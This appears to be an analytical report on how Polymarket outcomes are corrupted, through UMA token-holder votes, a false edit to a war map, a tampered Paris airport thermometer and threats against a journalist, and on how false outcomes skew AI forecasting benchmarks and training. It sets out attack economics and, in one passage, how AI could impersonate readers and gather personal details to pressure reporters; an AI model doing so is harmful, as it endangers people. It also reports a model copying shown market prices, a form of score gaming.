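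CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeated a report by the news service Wu Blockchain that one large holder, or "whale", had cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. Other outlets' figures come from the same report, so they don't corroborate it.

Critics called the vote a governance attack, meaning someone had used voting power to take money from other users. UMA's defenders replied that the oracle had worked as designed. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure", but promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

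The voters had followed the procedure, as the defenders said, but the answer was still false. Whether it was an attack depends on what the whale intended, and the evidence of that is weak. Wu Blockchain alleged that the whale had profited, but reports have not shown that the voters made much money from it. The whale also could not have won alone, even though UMA then required only a simple majority. It had 5 million of the 20 million votes and needed another 5 million, or a third of everyone else's.

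Some of those voters may have believed that a deal existed. Others may have expected "Yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty. This second explanation, shown in the second column of the table, requires no bribe, secret bet or conspiracy. If it is right, the vote "worked as designed", but the design is flawed because it gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect to win.

### The price of a majority

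UMA considers itself secure if buying 51% of its tokens would cost more than an attacker could gain by corrupting the vote. It accepts that the token's value must therefore rise as the money at stake grows. In practice, an attacker under the old rules needed a majority of only the tokens used to vote.

Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund after UMA whale swayed $500 billion Ukraine-U.S. mineral* valued the whale's tokens in the minerals vote at more than $7 million, which implies a price of about $1.40 each. If 20 million tokens were cast, a majority was just over 10 million, worth roughly $14 million. Nobody would have spent that much just to win the bet, because it was twice the total amount traded in the market, and buying that many tokens would have pushed up their price.

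But the buyer would still own the tokens afterwards, so the cost of corruption is the value the tokens lose, not the amount the attacker paid for them. If the scandal cut the price by 10%, someone with 10 million tokens would lose $1.4 million. A large holder who already had 5 million would lose $700,000, and the penalty for voting with the losing side would be only about $7,000. Whether an attack pays therefore depends mostly on how far the token's price falls, which nobody knows in advance. An attacker with bets on several disputed markets could also profit from each of them while bearing the loss on the tokens only once.

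In May 2025, UMA raised the threshold from a simple majority to the current 65% of all staked tokens. If the 20 million tokens in the minerals vote had been the entire stake, "Yes" would have needed 13 million. The whale would have needed 8 million tokens beyond its own 5 million, or over half of everyone else's tokens, compared with a third under a simple majority.

The higher threshold also makes it easier to block an answer. Holders of just over 35% of the stake can now prevent any result, whereas before it took about half. After four rounds without a result, UMA lets voters delete the question. Blocking a true answer can temporarily lock up other people's money, but it doesn't cause a payout on a false one.

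### A suit and some UFO files

What happened was less clear in the dispute over Volodymyr Zelenskyy's clothes than in the minerals case. Polymarket's market would resolve to "Yes" if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. The BBC and most other outlets that covered the outfit called it a suit.

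DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* set out the two sides. "Yes" traders argued that the rules depended on what the media reported, not on what UMA's voters thought of the jacket. "No" traders pointed to the jacket's unusual cut and the missing tie. They also had a precedent, since UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of them as one.

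The final answer was "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the total traded at $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, when the period the bet covered had ended or nearly ended. All of UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million. The comparison is alarming but imprecise, because the same shares can be traded many times. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, called such accusations "meritless" and told DL News that voters want the token to rise in value and so have reason to follow Polymarket's rules.

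The earlier ruling on a similar jacket, made a few weeks before, may have influenced the vote more than any plot did. Voters had to guess how others would vote, and that ruling was an obvious guide. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* argues that once "No" looked likely to win, voters had a financial reason to back it whatever they thought of the clothes.

The market price can have the same effect, because the odds stay public while the votes are secret. UMA warns voters not to vote according to Polymarket's odds, but recommends that they look at the odds as a check and do extra research before voting against a strong favourite. This is sensible when traders are better informed than voters, but it also lets people who have bet on an outcome influence voters by buying more of it.

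By the end of the $16 million UFO market, traders seem to have been forecasting the vote more than the event. The market was on whether the Trump administration would declassify files on UFOs in 2025, and it resolved to "Yes" on 10 December after two proposals and two disputes. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found no declassification order and no consensus of credible news reports, either of which might have justified that answer. The nearest thing was a set of Pentagon images of unexplained objects from 2022, posted as part of the department's routine releases. Traders also asked why a market on the same question with a deadline at the end of 2026 was still open, since a declassification in 2025 would have settled both.

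CryptoSlate pointed to traders who bought "Yes" at 99 cents or more shortly before the end. One paid about $615,000 at 99.8 cents, roughly ten hours before the result, to make around $1,230. Such a trade makes sense only for someone almost certain of the outcome. The buyer may have had inside knowledge of the votes, but the price was already at 99 cents, so most traders expected "Yes" by then. CryptoSlate's claim that the vote overruled the public consensus is hard to reconcile with that price, although traders who think that no files have come out may still pay 99 cents for "Yes" if they expect UMA's voters to say otherwise.

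A forecaster who reads that price as the chance of declassification will be badly misled. The Zelenskyy case is less serious in this respect, because either answer was defensible and different wording would have prevented the dispute. In the minerals and UFO markets, by contrast, the evidence for "Yes" was missing.

Clearer wording gives more power to whoever writes it. In June 2026, UMA's voters upheld "No" in a market on a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 complained that Polymarket had changed the rules and left the voters no choice but to ratify the result. If the trader was right, the voters followed a clarification that decided the bet, whereas the minerals voters had ignored Polymarket's clarification.

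### Voters with bets of their own

Polymarket's website describes UMA's token holders as "an impartial arbiter". Barron's (2026) tested this on a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

The match between voters' bets and their votes is weaker evidence of capture than it seems, because someone who sincerely reads the rules as meaning "No" will probably bet on "No" and vote for it too. A better test would recount each vote without the voters who had bets and check whether the result changed. Still, voters with bets have a conflict of interest, and UMA's penalty does little to offset it. A voter with $50,000 of staked tokens loses about $50 for a wrong vote, but could have about $50,000 bet on the outcome.

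Other investigations also found many conflicts, though their figures differ. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that at least 60% of active UMA voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts, but that only about one dispute in five had a voter with money on the outcome (summarised in The Defiant, 2026). The gap between one in five and 36 in 50 is too wide to be chance. The two newspapers probably counted different disputes or matched wallets to accounts differently. Both may have missed some conflicts, because neither could have found a bet placed from a wallet with no visible link to the voter.

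At least one voter has acknowledged regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them. The voter, known as "Scout", was a prominent member of UMA.rocks, a group that takes part in the votes. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reported that the group removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

Voting power is also concentrated. In July 2025, the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or roughly 30% of an average vote. By May 2026, according to the Journal, the ten largest wallets were casting more than half the votes in most disputed markets. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* describes a Bloomberg investigation that singled out nine anonymous wallets. These figures show that a handful of people could settle many disputes by agreeing among themselves.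 There may be fewer people than wallets, since the minerals whale reportedly used three. The figures measure different things, so they don't prove that concentration has risen.

The amount of money passing through these votes has grown quickly. Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts settled in April 2026, with more than $1 billion traded in them, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. For comparison, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put trading in all of Polymarket's disputed markets up to October 2025 at $972 million. (They also found that AI models could reproduce most of UMA's rulings, which doesn't establish that the rulings were correct.)

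### Approved proposers

The largest change since the minerals vote is the list of approved proposers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed the contract that implements the list, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025.

The case for a list of experienced proposers was strong but limited. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reported that the 37 addresses on the first list had made 96% of proposals over the previous three months, with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Some of the bad proposals came from newcomers encouraged by other users, who wanted to dispute the wrong answers and collect part of the deposits. The list should prevent this, and might have kept the premature "Yes" out of the minerals market.

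It does not change the vote itself. A second dispute still goes to the same token holders, with the same concentration of votes and the same bets on the outcome. Polymarket Guide records one participant's objection that the problem was in checking proposals, not making them, and that most of the approved addresses were bots. OpenZeppelin did not test the vote in its July 2026 audit of the newest contracts, because it treated UMA's voting system as a trusted component outside the audit's scope.

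The list may even increase the voters' control over outcomes. "Accuracy" means agreement with the final outcome, so a correct proposal that the voters overrule lowers a proposer's accuracy as much as a mistaken one. For anyone with fewer than 20 proposals in six months, a single overruled proposal puts them below the required 95%. The safest course for such a proposer is to avoid contentious markets or to propose whatever the largest voters are likely to accept.

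## How have the instruments and reports behind a bet been tampered with?

Careful proposers and honest voters will still settle a bet wrongly if the record they consult is false. The people who keep these records usually do so for other purposes and may not know that anyone is betting on them. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Polymarket bets depended on a think tank's war map, an airport thermometer and one sentence in a newspaper's live blog. Someone added a false Russian advance to the map, and someone probably tampered with the thermometer. Bettors threatened the reporter who wrote the sentence, but he did not change it.

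### A false advance on a war map

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the fighting in Ukraine for lawmakers, soldiers and journalists. Polymarket also uses the map to settle bets on who controls a place. One bet was on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of November 2025. Some reports describe it as a bet on the whole town, but The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) says it depended on one intersection. If so, a small change to the map was enough to decide the bet.

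404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* describes the basic sequence. Just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, the frontline map showed Russia in control of the town. The bet resolved to "Yes", and then the advance disappeared from the map. Russia had not taken the town, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for it more than two weeks later.

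The Institute for the Study of War confirmed part of this on 17 November. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) acknowledges and apologises for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", and says that the edit played no part in the institute's assessments and was gone before the next day's work began. The statement places the edit on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, but 10:48 UTC on 15 November was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, at the end of the previous night. The two accounts would agree if 404 Media's date were a day too early. The press reports all say that the edit came before the bet resolved, which matters because a later edit could not have decided the bet.

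Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few of them stood to make a profit of as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. A profit of 33,000% turns a $100 bet into a $33,000 gain, so the shares must have cost about 0.3 cents each. That price reflects how unlikely traders thought the capture was. Neither figure shows how much anyone won, because the percentage leaves out the size of each bet and the $1.3 million covers everyone's bets.

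On 18 November the institute removed one of its geospatial researchers from its website and from the list of the map's creators. A source with knowledge of the incident indicated to Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. The institute has not confirmed this or said whether it investigated internally.

The false advance appeared close to the deadline, in the place a bet depended on, and was gone by morning. The most likely explanation is that someone deliberately tried to win the bet, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has publicly shown that whoever made the edit held a bet, took money from someone who did, or even knew about the market. The institute's statement doesn't mention betting or a motive. The researcher's removal suggests that the institute blamed a member of staff, but an employer might also dismiss someone for a careless edit.

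Some traders now suspect an earlier change too. On 29 October, just before a market resolved, the institute's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not. This evidence is much weaker, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line and the institute has not disowned that change.

Polymarket's rules offered little protection against a false map. Struct, a prediction-market data site, reproduces the rules of a related contract on whether Russia would capture all of Myrnohrad by 30 November. They name the institute's map as the main source and allow DeepState's only if the first is unavailable. A falsified map is still available, so DeepState's map would not have served as a check. The rules also disregard any loss of control after a capture. That clause makes sense in a real battle, where a town can change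 hands twice, but a trader could also cite it to defend a payout on a capture that never happened.

After the incident, the institute began putting a note on the map while its team is editing, and another when the day's changes are final. Contracts could now count only the final version, which would prevent disputes over unfinished edits. The notes would not necessarily have stopped the Myrnohrad edit, because someone could secretly change the map at night, after the team has finished, while it still carries the "final" note. Preventing that depends on who can edit the map, which the statement does not cover.

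### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until 19 April 2026, it settled them on readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. A daily maximum is easy to corrupt because a single false reading can set it, and no later reading can bring it down. By contrast, a false rise of 5°C lasting ten minutes would add only about 0.03°C to the daily average.

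The station's temperature reading jumped 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike became the day's highest reading. On the 15th, the reading had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

Several long-shot bets paid off. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* identified an account less than a month old that won nearly $14,000 on 6 April by betting $735 that the temperature would reach 21°C. It made another $2,200 betting against 18°C. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that an account called xX25Xx made $21,398 on a $119 bet on 15 April. The stake was 20 times the account's usual one,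 and the owner later deleted the account.

Insurance Journal reports what appears to be the same trade and describes it as a bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. The odds fit this description, because the shares must have cost about half a cent each. At that price, other traders were almost certain that 18°C would remain the day's high, as they would have been after the afternoon peak.

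These winnings are suspicious, but someone could have won without touching the sensor. Anyone following the station's live readings could have seen the temperature jump and bought shares before the price caught up. A third account turned $500 into just over $3,000 by betting on 22°C for 15 April, which works out to around 17 cents a share. Shares would have cost far less just before the spike, when 22°C would have looked nearly impossible, so this trader may have bought earlier in the day or when the temperature was already rising.

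The weather data are better evidence of tampering than the bets. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that the spikes were "absent from every neighbouring observation". He also noticed that humidity plunged at about the same time on the 15th. Relative humidity falls when air warms, so the drop suggests that something heated the air around the instruments, not that someone altered a temperature in a file.

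Météo-France then inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had acted on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but it has not said what those findings were. Its statement is the strongest public evidence that someone interfered with the equipment, because the weather service had examined it and had no stake in the bets.

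The usual account of the case, that someone used a hairdryer, is speculation. Weather enthusiasts suggested it on internet forums, where others proposed a lighter. A CNN report carried by KEYT said the cause was unconfirmed, and Euronews (2026) reported that investigators were considering both physical and digital interference. No investigator has since publicly confirmed that a hairdryer was used.

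Paris prosecutors specialising in cybercrime opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's national office against cybercrime. France's gambling regulator, ANJ, disclosed this in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), which announced a 16 July order blocking Polymarket's website in France. ANJ issued the order mainly on the ground that Polymarket was promoting illegal gambling, but it also complained that the platform did not verify its users' identities. The lack of identity checks may be slowing the investigation, since detectives have to connect a person at the airport with an anonymous account. In late August Claims Journal (2026) still called the case "suspected tampering", and by early December there were no reports of an arrest or a charge.

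The known winnings from the two evenings were about $40,000, out of roughly $1.4 million bet on the two contracts. The possible harm was far greater, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings, choosing runways and spacing aircraft. Some insurance policies also pay out automatically when a reading at the airport crosses a set level. Hallali noticed the spikes because the company monitors the station for clients with such policies.

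Polymarket responded by settling the contracts on readings from a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. This shifted bettors' incentive to tamper from the sensor at Charles de Gaulle to the one at Le Bourget.

### Threats over one sentence

On 10 March 2026, during Iran's missile attacks on Israel, an explosion shook Beit Shemesh, a town near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit open ground outside the town and injured nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened next.

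Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if the debris landed in Israel and caused damage. So the bet depended on whether a warhead or wreckage had fallen, a detail that hardly mattered to people who hadn't bet. Fabian's report supported "Yes". Traders who had bet on "No" pointed out that the Israeli military's daily summary listed no missile strikes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), "No" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

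On the day of the explosion, a stranger emailed Fabian and politely asked him to correct his article. Fabian replied that, as far as he knew from the military, it had been a warhead, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large blast. More strangers wrote with the same request. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to promise one of them a correction, and a user on X asked him whether it was real. The forgery could have misled traders, or the token holders voting on the dispute, even if the article never changed.

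One bettor also promised a journalist at another outlet a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Just after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began threatening Fabian on WhatsApp. He wrote that if Fabian made "us" lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He also said that changing the report would earn Fabian money. He mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and later gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

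Fabian went to the police and published the story. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. It did not say whether it could help identify the people behind them.

Fabian told the Washington Post, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he had considered giving in because the detail "doesn't really matter". He decided against it partly because he expected the bettors to come back with other demands. He remained confident that a warhead had landed, citing the size of the explosion and what the military had told him. A military spokesperson had nothing to add when the newspaper asked. Some of the people who wrote to him may have sincerely believed he was wrong, but that does not excuse the forgery, the offers of money or the threats.

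Reports give very different sums for this market because they count different things. The crypto site Parameter (2026) gives the highest.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $200,000 | Money at stake when 10 March ended | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| $7 million | Further bets placed during the dispute | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Over $14 million | All bets on the 10 March contract, as of about 16 March | Fabian |
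| $17 million | The size of the market, probably a later total | Parameter |
| $900,000 | The loss Haim said he and others faced | Fabian |
| $1.6 million and $1.3 million | What two traders would win on "Yes" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| About $400,000 each | What two other traders would win on "No" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The first two amounts do not add up to $14 million, probably because a running total of bets includes shares that traders bought and later sold. The individual positions are the best guide to the motive, because each trader's gain or loss might make a threat seem worthwhile. Nobody has verified Haim's figure.

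The $7 million arrived after the explosion, when nothing more could happen on the ground, so the latecomers were betting on how UMA's voters would rule. It was 35 times the amount at stake when the day ended. These bets made a minor detail worth more than $1 million to some traders, and the attempts to change the record grew more aggressive during those same days.

### When a correction helps the attacker

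The Myrnohrad and Paris bets each depended on one source, and both paid out before anyone had established what was wrong with it. The institute removed the false advance within hours, but the Myrnohrad bet had already resolved. Météo-France's complaint did not prevent the Paris payouts either. Checking a second map or a nearby weather station would probably have exposed both errors, and waiting a day or two might have as well.

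Fabian's case complicates both remedies. Several outlets may appear to confirm a report when they are all repeating one reporter. One person emailed Fabian to complain that his report was "causing a chain of errors", then sent a screenshot the next morning from an Indian news site that had quoted Fabian. A longer wait also gave the bettors more time to threaten him. They were demanding what he believed was a false correction, whereas a true one should have reversed the Myrnohrad payout. If platforms promise to follow any later correction, they will give losing traders a stronger reason to pressure whoever can issue it.

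The three cases also required different kinds of access. The map edit needed someone who could change the institute's map, and the tampering in Paris appears, based on the physical findings, to have needed someone at the sensor. Fabian's harassers needed only his contact details, and reporters make themselves easy to reach because they want the public to send them information. Fabian worries that other journalists would accept a share of the winnings. A report quietly changed for money would be much harder to detect than a threat that the victim publishes.

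AI played no known part in any of the three cases. It would most likely have been used to forge the screenshot, but ordinary image software can fake an email, and Fabian does not mention AI. More capable AI would be little help to someone who has to reach a thermometer in person. It would be more useful for pressuring reporters, because it could pose as many different concerned readers, forge supporting documents and gather personal details, all of which Fabian's harassers did on a small scale.

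### Objections from the people who keep the records

The Institute for the Study of War had never agreed to the use of its maps to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the practice. Its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026), revised on 8 January 2026, now forbids relying on its materials for transactions, including "markets and speculative markets".

DeepState, the Ukrainian project whose map Polymarket named as a backup, also objected when Polyglobe displayed its map alongside bets on the war. Polyglobe is a service run by the people behind the Pentagon Pizza Watch account. Meduza (2025) reported that DeepState said it had never authorised "some bookmaker service" to use the map. DeepState suspected that Polyglobe had either copied the map's data or used a free connection meant, in words quoted by DL News, for "humanitarian and military needs". Polyglobe's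 operators apologised and removed the map.

Polyglobe needed DeepState's data to display the map, but a betting contract can be settled by anyone who looks at the public map it names. A data provider therefore cannot technically block this use, and it is unclear whether terms of use could stop a platform abroad. Providers still face many of the consequences. The institute had to apologise to its readers, Météo-France had to inspect a station and go to the police, and Fabian had to report death threats. The providers earn nothing from these bets and have no obligation to the traders who rely on their records.

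The Weather Company has agreed to provide data for settling bets on Kalshi. Gizmodo reported that Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature would use this data from 14 August 2026, instead of figures from the National Weather Service. The Weather Company says that each value will come with a documented method that its meteorologists have reviewed, and that some values will combine several observation sources. Heating one sensor should change a combined value less, but traders may find it harder to check a calculated temperature than a public reading from one station. The Weather Company also has a business relationship with Kalshi, and plans to show Kalshi's odds to some users of its website and app.

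## What does a false outcome do to a forecaster's score?

The Myrnohrad bet paid out on a Russian advance that had not happened. Suppose a forecaster who never placed a bet had given the capture a 1% chance. Anyone who scored that forecast against Polymarket's answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.9801 instead of 0.0001, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Forecast | Score if the record correctly says "No" | Score if it falsely says "Yes" | Increase |
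|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.98 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

When a question that should resolve "No" is resolved "Yes", the Brier score of a forecaster who gave the event probability f worsens by 1 − 2f. The increase is therefore largest for forecasters who were most confident in the correct answer, and zero for someone who answered 50%. Five such errors in 500 questions add 5 × 0.98 ÷ 500, or 0.0098, to the average score of a forecaster who gave each of the five events a 1% chance.

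### Small gaps at the top

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a live benchmark that regularly tests AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In March 2026, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reported scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems. Five false outcomes could raise one side's score by more than half of that 0.017 gap.

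The gap has since closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was ahead by 0.0047 on questions taken from prediction platforms.

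Comparing 0.0098 with these gaps exaggerates the danger when rivals answer the same questions, because a false outcome worsens all their scores. If one forecaster gave 1% and another 6%, a false "Yes" worsens the first forecaster's score by 0.98 and the second's by 0.88. The difference between their scores shifts by 0.10, twice the difference between their forecasts. Five such errors in 500 questions would shift the difference between their average scores by only 0.001.

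However, the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have not answered the same questions. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so a false outcome on one of their questions would not directly affect the AI systems' scores. To account for the different questions, ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On platform questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A false outcome makes the market price look wrong too, so it barely changes the adjusted score of a forecaster who agreed with the market.

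Forecasters who disagreed with the market have less protection. One false outcome changes their adjusted score by twice the distance between their forecast and the price, divided by the number of questions. The superforecasters' score on platform questions is based on only 57 resolved questions. A false "Yes" on one where their forecast was 13 points below the price would worsen that score by about 0.0046, almost exactly Cassi's lead.

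Luck is still a larger problem than false outcomes. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval is about seven times as wide as Cassi's lead, so the ranking would be uncertain even if every outcome were correct.

### Predicting the record instead of the event

The Brier score is popular because it is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But the score is calculated from the recorded outcome, so it rewards forecasters for stating their beliefs about what will be recorded rather than what will actually happen.

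Suppose the true chance that the river at Northbridge reaches 4 metres is p, and that a true "No" becomes a false "Yes" with probability a. The chance that the record will say "Yes" is then

q = p + (1 − p)a.

A forecaster who reports f has an expected score of

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when f equals q. With p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, the best report is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. In 10,000 such cases, there would be about 100 real floods and 495 false ones. A forecaster who honestly reports 1% does about 0.0025 (0.0495²) worse per question than one who reports 5.95%.

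The 5.95% forecast is the useful one for a trader, because the bet pays on the recorded outcome, but it is six times too high for someone deciding whether to evacuate Northbridge. Anyone choosing a forecaster by score would still trust the one who gave it, and the honest forecaster would appear to underestimate floods when forecasts are compared with recorded outcomes.

The 5% is only an illustration. Confirmed false outcomes make up a tiny share of Polymarket's settled bets. If *a* were 0.1%, the best report would be about 1.1%, and the distortion would hardly matter. It becomes serious for groups of questions that are unusually easy or profitable to corrupt.

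The derivation above applies to the Brier score itself. Since March 2026, ForecastBench's public leaderboard has displayed a "Brier Index", which converts the square root of the average score into a percentage and slightly complicates the incentive. Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index was also strictly proper. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and said that it did not affect the ranking.

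### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Random errors mostly cancel over many questions, because a clerk who occasionally types the wrong answer does not know which forecaster the mistake will hurt. Suppose two forecasters always differ by 10 percentage points, and each is higher about half the time. Every false outcome then moves the difference between their total scores by 0.20 in one direction or the other. Five errors split three to two move that difference by 0.20, whereas five in the same direction move it by 1.00.

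Random errors in both directions don't cancel completely. They pull the best report towards 50%, which favours cautious forecasters over bold ones. On a question that is almost certain to end in "No", nearly every error must be a false "Yes". Near-certain questions are common. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's platform questions had a market price within 5 points of 0% or 100%.

Someone who corrupts an outcome for money has a reason to choose questions with a very unlikely answer, because shares in that answer cost little, as they did in the Myrnohrad bet. Well-informed forecasters give such answers the lowest probabilities, so each false outcome does nearly the maximum damage to their scores, and the errors all penalise the same kind of forecaster. The attacker can cause this damage without knowing that a benchmark uses the question.

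An attacker who wanted to change a ranking would look for questions on which the systems' forecasts differ widely. If one system gave an event 60% and its rival gave it 1%, a single false "Yes" would change the gap between their scores by 1.18 before averaging, nearly six times as much as the clerk's mistake.

### From a platform's ruling to a benchmark's truth

ForecastBench takes half its questions from four prediction platforms: Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Until a platform resolves a question, Karger and colleagues score forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast on that platform. After that, they score them against the platform's ruling, which they call "ground truth". If the benchmark had included the Ukraine minerals market, it would have recorded that Ukraine agreed to the deal in March 2025. Including the UFO market would have worsened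 a sceptical forecaster's score even before the vote, as soon as the price reached 99 cents.

The other half comes from datasets, such as economic statistics, share prices, counts of protests and riots, and facts listed on Wikipedia. ForecastBench rescores these questions every night against the latest available data, so it can take corrections into account. One early question asked whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date. The reading came from Météo-France, the service whose airport thermometer someone apparently tampered with. If Météo-France corrected a false reading at Abbeville, the forecasters' scores could change too, as long as DBnomics, which republishes the data, included the correction.

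Platform questions have no comparable safeguard. Karger and colleagues describe the score after a platform's ruling as definitive, and give no rule for questions that a platform annuls. Dominus compared the difficulty adjustments of 2,987 platform questions over five days in August 2026 and found that none had changed. A reversed outcome would have changed the adjustment, so no reversal reached the scores during that time. The period is too short to show how the benchmark would handle one.

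In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) built KalshiBench from resolved yes-or-no contracts on a single platform, Kalshi, and removed those with ambiguous rules or no recorded outcome. This would probably exclude annulled contracts. Nel argues that Kalshi's legally binding criteria ensure "unambiguous ground truth", but describes no step for later corrections. Binding criteria determine who gets paid, but the reading used to settle a contract can still be false. Removing ambiguous contracts should prevent some disputes, but a clearly worded contract that relies on a corrupted source would pass the filter.

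A few false outcomes could overturn some findings but not others. Nel tested five AI models on 300 questions, and only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of "Yes", 40%. Its advantage was about 0.013, which five or six false "Yes" outcomes would have erased if they fell on questions where it had given 1%. Nel also found that when the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Corruption would have to be far more common than is known to explain errors that frequent.

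Other researchers then reuse the outcomes, as Kota did with those from KalshiBench. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 500 ForecastBench outcomes, 334 of them originally from Polymarket, in an experiment on planting false news. A vote by UMA token holders can thus decide a Polymarket bet, be recorded as the correct answer in ForecastBench and end up in a paper whose readers may not have heard of UMA. A correction would have to pass through Polymarket and ForecastBench to reach the paper.

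### Training on recorded outcomes

Resolved questions are also training material. Karger and colleagues publish ForecastBench's questions and outcomes with forecasts from people and models, many including written reasoning. They intend others to train language models, including specialised forecasters, on the collection and place no restrictions on its use.

A model trained to minimise its Brier score on these outcomes would learn to predict the recorded outcome, for the reason derived above. If it could not tell the 10,000 Northbridge cases apart, it would forecast 5.95% for each. If the false outcomes shared a recognisable feature, such as dependence on a single sensor, the model could learn to raise its forecasts only for questions with that feature. Training that rewards the reasoning behind successful forecasts might do more harm, because a false "Yes" would reward reasoning based on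 a misreading of the evidence.

Testing the model on new questions from the same platform would not expose the problem. If those outcomes were corrupted in the same way, the model would score better for having learned the pattern. Finding the error would require a test set whose outcomes someone had checked against other records. Once someone corrects an outcome, a benchmark's operators can recalculate its leaderboard overnight, but a trained model keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

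The size of the effect would depend on how often outcomes are false and whether the errors form a pattern. A few unrelated errors among thousands of training examples should have very little effect on a model.

### Checks that need no outcome

Forecasts can be scored against the market price before a question resolves, so that a false outcome doesn't affect the score. This works when the price is a good estimate, but it rewards copying. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. By August 2026, according to Dominus, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown. A price can also include traders' expectations of a false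 ruling, as the UFO market's did, so agreement with it does not show that a forecaster is right about the event.

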